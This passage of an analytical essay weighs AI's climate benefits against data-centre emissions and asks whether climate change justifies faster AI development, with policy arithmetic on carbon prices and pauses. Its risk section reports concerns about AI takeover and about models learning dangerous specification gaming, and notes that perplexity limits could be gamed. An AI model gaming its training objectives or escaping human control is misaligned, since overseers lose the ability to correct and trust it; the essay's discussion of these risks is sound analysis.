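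The model covers one period and one climate benefit of AI, which is help in adapting to a warmer world. It leaves out AI's help in cutting emissions because the researchers consider that slower and less certain. It therefore can't show whether AI helps the climate more than it harms it, but it does explain why building renewables for data centres may not be enough to end their use of fossil fuels.

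A second reply is that climate tools need very little of this computing. Spencer and Singh write that models built for one field typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than frontier models. By the estimates given earlier, Quartz Solar's claimed savings offset a year of its computers' emissions in under 20 minutes.

This reply defends the tools against the charge of carbon debt, but it also weakens the case for the data centres. If a solar forecast needs six graphics processors, its savings can't justify a site with 100,000 of them. Joshi makes that argument against the technology companies, and it holds for most tools in use today. Agents based on frontier models are the main exception, and their savings would have to be weighed against much higher electricity use.

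### Policies on pace

The delay rule gives a rough idea of what to require of a new data centre. One that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. On gas power at 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, it emits about 350,000 tonnes, which do $70 million of damage at $200 a tonne. Making it wait a year for clean supply is worthwhile on climate grounds only if the value of its services would exceed the cost of providing them by less than $70 million a year. Many AI data centres would probably exceed that margin, since a site of this size costs billions of dollars. At the same $200 a tonne, paying up to $80 more per megawatt-hour for clean power would be better than burning gas. A condition on the power supply therefore usually makes more sense than a general pause, as long as someone can build the clean plant in time.

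Such a condition only works if it requires new plants, on the same grid, that produce power in the hours when the data centre uses it. Allianz found that identical workloads can cause up to 24 times more emissions in one place than in another, depending on how carbon-intensive the electricity is. A strict rule in one country may still push developers to another with a dirtier grid. Many existing rules deal with cost instead. Spencer and Singh report that from January 2027 Virginia will have a separate tariff, with minimum charges and exit fees, for customers that use more than 25 megawatts fairly constantly. That protects other customers' bills but does not make the electricity cleaner.

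Regulators can also let data centres connect sooner in return for using less power at peak times. The IEA calculates that existing electricity systems have room for all the new data centres expected by 2035 if they can cut their demand for 0.1% to 1% of the year, or about 9 to 88 hours. This saves money on new lines and power stations but does little for emissions, because the data centres still run for the other 99% of the year. Regulators therefore also need to make clean power a condition of connecting.

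A carbon price would cover more emissions than any rule for data centres. At $50 a tonne, it would add $20 to a megawatt-hour of gas power, or $17.5 million a year for the 100-megawatt site. Electricity is a small part of a data centre's costs, so the price would hardly slow construction, but it would favour clean suppliers. It would also apply to the extra oil that AI helps produce and the extra consumption from AI-driven growth, and it would make every tool that saves fuel more valuable. Sterman and Turliuk recommend a carbon price for these reasons. However, it is politically difficult. Roy and Dolphin described a national price in the United States as "more distant than ever", although several states have their own.

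Regulators need disclosure to enforce conditions and check forecasts, although disclosure doesn't cut emissions by itself. Official forecasts can be badly wrong. The British government once expected emissions from AI data centres to peak at 0.142 million tonnes a year and now says they could reach 123 million tonnes over ten years, according to the Irish Examiner's *Climate impact of AI vastly underestimated amid warning over data centres*. The newspaper calls this an increase of more than 100 times. The new estimate averages 12.3 million tonnes a year, about 87 times the old peak, which is still enough to undermine a national carbon plan. The most useful disclosures would be each site's hourly electricity use and its sources of power.

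The World Economic Forum's *How tech giants can scale AI without breaking their climate commitments* (2025) recommends that technology companies invest in carbon removal now. Removal can offset AI's emissions without waiting for AI to reduce emissions elsewhere, but a company should buy clean power first wherever that costs less per tonne. Removing a tonne years after emitting it also does not undo the damage that Sterman and Turliuk describe.

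Governments could also support the tools themselves by paying for shared datasets, common data standards, staff training and field trials, and by letting utilities earn a return on software as they do on power lines. Policies to promote AI in energy cover less than half of the world's energy demand, according to the IEA, so there is room to do more. The money should go where it shortens a delay. A $100 million programme that brought the 10-million-tonne tool into use a year sooner would return 20 times its cost in avoided damage. A forecast on the scale of Quartz Solar is worth about $60 million a year at the developer's own estimate, so the programme would have to bring at least two such tools into use a year sooner for the avoided damage to cover its cost.

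## Whether climate change is a reason to develop AI faster

Paying for shared data or field trials speeds up climate tools without speeding up the development of AI itself. Some technology leaders go further and argue that the world should build more capable AI sooner because it could help address climate change. If they are right, every pause in AI development slows progress on climate change, and companies and governments should consider that delay when they discuss limits on AI.

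### The advocates

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued at an AI summit in autumn 2024 that AI's energy needs would far exceed any savings from conservation (Computing, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals*). He said the world would miss its climate goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it", and concluded, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it" (ITPro). The AI critic Gary Marcus replied in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* that Schmidt has a large stake in companies building AI.

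OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, wrote in a September 2024 essay that AI would bring "astounding triumphs". PC Gamer's *OpenAI's CEO vision of humanity's AI-powered glorious future* lists three of them: fixing the climate, establishing a space colony and discovering all of physics. Temple (2024), in MIT Technology Review, called this a promise "that no one is in a position to make".

Demis Hassabis told an audience at Stanford that he founded DeepMind on a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else (McDowell 2026). He predicts a golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years, with new materials that solve the energy crisis through fusion or solar power (Lichtenberg 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*). In a podcast transcribed by Versolexis, he also named better batteries and a room-temperature superconductor among his aims.

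Bill Gates agrees about the benefits but doesn't want to hurry. *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026) lists clean energy and climate change among the hard problems on which AI can speed up innovation, for instance by helping nuclear researchers choose experiments. In the same essay, he called for a plan to make sure the good outweighs the bad. He told Fried (2026, *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*) that there is "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course. He would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, although he doesn't expect one. In September he warned that AI could drive events that kill a billion people (Scribner 2026, *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*). In December he urged Congress to take seven steps on AI, starting in January (Gates, *My open letter to Congress about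 AI*).

Andrew Beebe's September 2026 Heatmap essay, *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks*, is the most recent case for AI from within the climate industry. Beebe begins by acknowledging that Google's emissions in 2024 were more than 50% higher than five years earlier, and that the company is working with a developer on a gas plant of nearly a gigawatt for a Texas data centre. He then cites the American Airlines contrail trial as an example of AI's benefits. The trial is good evidence for climate tools but weak evidence for building frontier AI faster, because the contrail forecast came from a narrow model.

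Latitude Media reports that Beebe, managing director of Obvious Ventures, led a $30 million funding round for Zanskar, which uses AI to find geothermal energy. Investing in such companies gives him a close view of what they can do and a reason to be optimistic about them. According to a separate Heatmap article, it is debatable whether the "generative science" his firm backs is yet transforming climate technology.

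### Four premises

Of these five people, only Schmidt argues directly against constraining AI because of the climate. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Frontier AI would greatly reduce the harm from climate change.
2. Existing technology, including narrow machine learning, would not do so in time.
3. Getting frontier AI sooner would bring that reduction forward by enough to matter.
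4. The extra risk from building it faster is smaller than the gain.

The conclusion is less certain than any one premise. Someone who gives each of the four premises a 70% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument about a 24% chance of holding (0.7⁴).

### What frontier AI can do for energy research

The case that frontier AI can do original science is much stronger now than when Schmidt and Altman spoke. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859.

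Results outside mathematics have been good too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes general-purpose models designing new proteins, which usually requires specialised software. About 11% of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

Success in mathematics shows that AI can reason about hard problems, but progress in energy also depends on how fast people can test AI's ideas. A computer can check a formal proof without an experiment, while testing a protein takes a laboratory, and testing a reactor takes a site, a licence and several billion dollars.

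In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis judges whether a problem suits AI by looking for a huge number of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective to minimise or maximise. The table gives rough judgments of whether five energy and climate problems meet these conditions.

| Problem | Many possible solutions | Data or a simulator | Clear objective |
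|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling a fusion plasma | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Running a power grid | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it includes the safety limits |
| Finding a battery material | Yes | Partly, since few laboratories publish failures | Mostly: capacity, lifetime and cost |
| Getting approval for a power line | Yes | Little | No, because landowners and electricity customers want different things |
| Agreeing an international climate deal | Yes | Very little | No |

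Hassabis also said that AI still lacked consistency and the creativity to pose a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Proving the hypothesis doesn't show that an AI could have posed it. The ability to pose new questions matters less for energy, where researchers already know many of the questions, such as how to store electricity cheaply for weeks.

Frontier AI could also increase emissions, since oil companies can use it for research too. Luers, Koomey and colleagues write in *Will AI accelerate or delay the race to net-zero emissions?* that AI's indirect effects could vastly exceed its direct ones and might be positive or negative. They add that scientists "simply don't know how all that will pan out". It is plausible that AI would greatly reduce climate harm, but that depends on who uses it and for what. Sterman and Turliuk object, as Walsh reports, that the vast majority of AI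 today isn't used on climate or other environmental problems.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the US programme for AI in science, by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. Its aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7% a year.

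Climate change isn't the stated reason for the programme. The computing specialist Lockwood reproduces the order's examples of priority fields, which include nuclear fission, fusion and critical materials but not climate. The programme could still cut emissions a great deal if it made fission or fusion cheaper.

By its first anniversary, the Genesis Mission had launched 297 research projects at 369 institutions and switched on its first supercomputer, Lux, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). Partners had promised $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing, up from the more than $800 million reported in July (Department of Energy, 2026). A $293 million call for proposals drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks.

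Two of the projects directly concern energy. Prometheus, with 32 partners, will apply AI to the design, licensing, construction and operation of nuclear plants. GridFM 2.0 aims to simulate up to a billion grid scenarios in 24 hours. At that speed, planners could examine far more combinations of weather, demand and failures, provided the simulations are consistent with the grid's physical limits.

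These are mostly inputs and plans. During the mission's first year, its director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop, "We're going to show quite a lot of results this year". There has been some technical progress. Gil told Congress that the department had built workflows in which supercomputers conduct experiments and refine them autonomously (AIP). But the anniversary figures cover projects, money and machines, not avoided emissions. One year is too short to expect any, since the department announced the last of the 297 awards only in October (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026)).

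Evaluating the mission will also require a baseline. In Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. If money did come from other research, evaluators should subtract what that research would have achieved from the mission's results. They should also not measure productivity by the number of published papers, because AI can now produce hundreds of them.

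### Whether existing tools are enough

Clean technology has already improved the emissions outlook without help from frontier AI. Gates pointed out in October 2025 that the IEA had cut its forecast for 2040 emissions from 50 to 30 gigatonnes over a decade (Fortune 2025). He credits innovation that made solar, wind, batteries and electric cars no more expensive than dirtier alternatives.

Both sides can use this example. It shows that the world can make large cuts with existing technology, but also that new technology helps when politics is difficult, because people will buy a clean product that costs less even if their government has no climate policy. Thirty gigatonnes is still far from zero. Steel, cement and long-distance flight lack cheap clean options, and AI might help find them.

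Schmidt expects the world to miss its climate goals because people aren't organised to meet them, which fits badly with his solution of more capable AI. If he is right about the cause, better AI will help only where it makes clean technology so cheap that people need less organisation, or where it helps them organise. Governments can adopt strong climate policies without waiting for a better model, although many have failed to do so for decades.

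The premise is therefore partly true. Existing tools could solve most of the problem if governments used them, but they won't fully solve it under current policies.

### From the laboratory to the market

Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries took more than 30 years to get from invention to the first commercial product, and another 20 to reach a mass market, according to the Bezos Earth Fund's *The Future of Energy is Forward*. The fund, which pays for climate projects, concludes that the world needs AI to develop such technologies faster. The same history also suggests a limit on how much AI can help.

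Suppose laboratory research takes up 15 of those 50 years and AI makes it ten times faster. The research then takes 1.5 years, but the other 35 years don't change, so the total falls only to 36.5 years. A technology that starts in 2027 would reach a mass market in 2063 instead of 2077. Saving more than 13 years is a big improvement, but 2063 is too late for most climate targets.

AI could also shorten the later stages by helping engineers design factories and find faults in early products. If it also halved the remaining 35 years, the total would fall to 19 years and the date would be 2046. Some inventions can skip much of the wait. A better electrolyte that works in an existing battery factory might spread within a few years, while a new kind of reactor needs its own supply chain, trained staff and regulator. Walsh adds that developers also have to win community acceptance, which they can't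 do through laboratory work.

### The value of one year

The benefit of a faster start depends on those dates. If a useful AI system arrives a year sooner and the later steps take as long as before, the clean technology also arrives a year sooner. At best, the whole world then reaches zero emissions a year earlier.

Suppose emissions stay at 38 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide a year until AI makes clean technology cheap, and then decline steadily to zero over 30 years. Starting the decline a year sooner lowers emissions by about 1.3 gigatonnes a year for 30 years, or 38 gigatonnes in all. A faster or slower decline gives the same total reduction, because an earlier start removes one year at the starting level.

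warming avoided = 38 × 0.45 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.02 °C

damage avoided = 38 billion tonnes × $200 = $7.6 trillion

Both opponents and supporters of faster AI can cite the same 38 gigatonnes. Opponents can point to the temperature change of 0.02 °C, which nobody would notice because natural variation often moves the global average by 0.1 °C from one year to the next. Supporters can point to the cost of the damage, which is about ten times the $745 billion that Beebe expects Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to spend in 2026. The temperature change is small because warming builds up over decades of emissions, and the damage is large because even slight warming affects billions of people for centuries.

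The likely gain from a year's head start is much smaller than this bound. Many emissions cuts will happen without frontier AI. If only a third of the 38 gigatonnes depends on frontier AI, and AI has a 50% chance of delivering that third, the expected saving is about 6.3 gigatonnes, worth $1.3 trillion. AI-driven growth would also add emissions. At roughly 0.3 gigatonnes a year for each 1% of extra output, a world economy 1% larger for 20 years would add 6 gigatonnes, cancelling nearly all of the expected saving.

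The gain could also be larger. A five-year delay could result in as much as 190 gigatonnes of extra emissions, or nearly 0.09 °C of warming. Slightly less warming might also keep an ice sheet or a rainforest from crossing a threshold, and a fixed price per tonne may undervalue that benefit.

A government deciding where to spend money also needs to compare faster AI with direct emissions cuts. If direct cuts cost $50 a tonne, $10 billion would avoid 200 million tonnes, as much as bringing full decarbonisation forward by about two days. The four companies spend $10 billion in about five days, so the same money might at best bring AI forward by five days. Faster AI would avoid more emissions if it brought decarbonisation forward by more than 40% of that time. If it managed only 10%, the direct cuts would avoid about four times as much.

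### AI for permits and negotiation

Advocates can reply that AI will also help with the political and administrative obstacles. It already drafts nuclear licensing documents and speeds up grid connection studies. A more capable model could summarise thousands of public comments or find a power line route that affects fewer homes.

Using AI to speed up paperwork helps most where paperwork causes the delay, but in many disputes people understand the proposal and don't want it. Opponents can also use AI to write longer and better objections, which officials must read. Today's models can already draft documents and summarise comments, so this use gives little reason to develop the next generation faster.

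Negotiation is a more ambitious use of AI. *Discussion with Claude on AI and global warming* (Friedman, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests using AI to look for compromises and asks, "Can we find an answer that the world can agree on?" In the post, Anthropic's Claude says the bottleneck in meeting climate targets "has been political and economic, not scientific". A chatbot's opinion is weak evidence, but this one matches Temple's objection that technological breakthroughs alone can't solve global warming.

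An AI mediator could draft thousands of possible deals and estimate what each country would gain or lose. Suppose a carbon price would leave two countries better off by $10 billion each and a third worse off by $5 billion. The mediator could propose that the two winners together pay the third $6 billion, which would leave all three better off. But the winners would still have to trust the figures, pay the money and keep paying after an election. Many climate negotiations fail over such commitments rather than for lack of proposals.

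### The risk of losing control

The premise about risk is harder to defend now that people who build AI are publicly worried about the danger. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said in November 2026 that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training is teaching models a more dangerous form of specification gaming.

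Since his 2024 essay, Altman has also put conditions on developing AI quickly. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender human control.

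We can use the delay rule from the previous section to compare this risk with the climate gain, and counting deaths avoids putting a dollar value on a catastrophe. Daniel Bressler estimated in *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021) that, in a high-emissions world, every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide causes about one extra death by 2100. At that rate, 38 gigatonnes would cause about 8.6 million deaths.

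Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill a billion people, the number Gates used. Delaying AI development by a year would then prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than about 0.9 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the threshold is about 0.1 points. Both thresholds assume that the delay would set back all decarbonisation by a full year. If it set decarbonisation back by only a tenth as much, the thresholds would fall to 0.09 and 0.01 points.

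Someone who shares Christiano's view will find these thresholds easy to meet. If the risk is 20%, for example, a year of safety research only has to lower it to 19% to beat the highest threshold. Someone who thinks a takeover is extremely unlikely can use the same formula to reject the delay.

Advocates of speed have a better argument if they accept the risk and reply that a delay may not reduce it. If one careful company stops and its rivals continue, less careful developers may end up with the most capable AI. A pause also achieves little if nobody uses the time to improve safety. Gates doubts that governments will agree to slow down together. The climate argument therefore depends more on whether a slowdown would be coordinated and what researchers would do with the time than on the climate itself.

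Developing AI faster may have other benefits, for instance in medicine, that would change the overall comparison. But these are separate reasons to hurry, and someone who relies on them no longer needs the climate argument.

### What the current pacing proposals would cost the climate

The pauses that companies have announced are short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

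If a six-week training pause delayed full decarbonisation by six weeks, it would add about 4.4 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide, causing 0.002 °C of warming. The real effect should be far smaller, because other companies would keep working and Anthropic's smaller-scale research would continue. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

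If a three-day pause also delays useful capabilities by three days, it adds at most 0.3 gigatonnes of CO2, which would do about $60 billion in damage. By Bressler's estimate, those emissions would cause about 70,000 deaths, so the pause is justified if it lowers the chance of a billion deaths by at least one in 14,000. A delay this short may also do little for safety, but climate change is not a strong reason to oppose it.

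OpenAI's proposed limits could last longer, so their effect depends on what they measure. The company suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make specification gaming worse.

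One advantage of a limit based on text prediction is that it wouldn't restrict climate work that uses models to forecast wind or control plasma, because those models don't predict text. It would affect general-purpose research agents, but companies could keep using any model below the limit.

### Speeding up climate tools alone

Gates has written that he wishes the world could get AI's benefits quickly and delay its problems, but that both are arriving at once (Gates, in *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*). In much of climate and energy work, the benefits can be separated from the problems. A government can pay for solar forecasts, methane repairs and grid software while supporting limits on frontier AI.

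Contrail avoidance is a good example, since *Operation Blue Skies* most needs the cooperation of airlines and air traffic controllers. AlphaFold, which Hassabis cites as proof that AI can solve scientific problems, was also built for one task. In *The Algorithmic Planet*, Michalak and Platt (2026) say AI's main opportunity in climate science is to help researchers refine, calibrate and test their models against observations. That improves predictions of future climate, which helps people adapt but doesn't cut emissions by itself.

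The separation is weaker for research agents. A frontier model that can plan experiments across chemistry, physics and engineering may find a battery that no narrow model would. Narrow tools also borrow methods from frontier research, so a long slowdown there would eventually slow them too. And a company can't easily release a model that excels at designing catalysts without it also being useful for designing poisons.

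Governments can still treat the uses differently. Gates proposes taxing AI use and robots but exempting purely beneficial applications such as medicine and education, and a government could exempt climate tools too. It could also give energy researchers supervised priority access to existing frontier models, which would speed up their work without requiring a more capable model.

Existing models can already help with much climate and energy work. A shortage of capable AI was not among the main barriers that energy companies reported to the IEA. If a utility takes three years to install a forecasting tool, a six-week delay to a frontier model won't hold it up. Slowing frontier AI would delay climate progress more if researchers learned to use each new model as soon as it came out and laboratories could test its ideas as fast as it produced them. Funding more laboratories and training more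 staff would help meet both conditions, and would also cut emissions sooner with today's AI.
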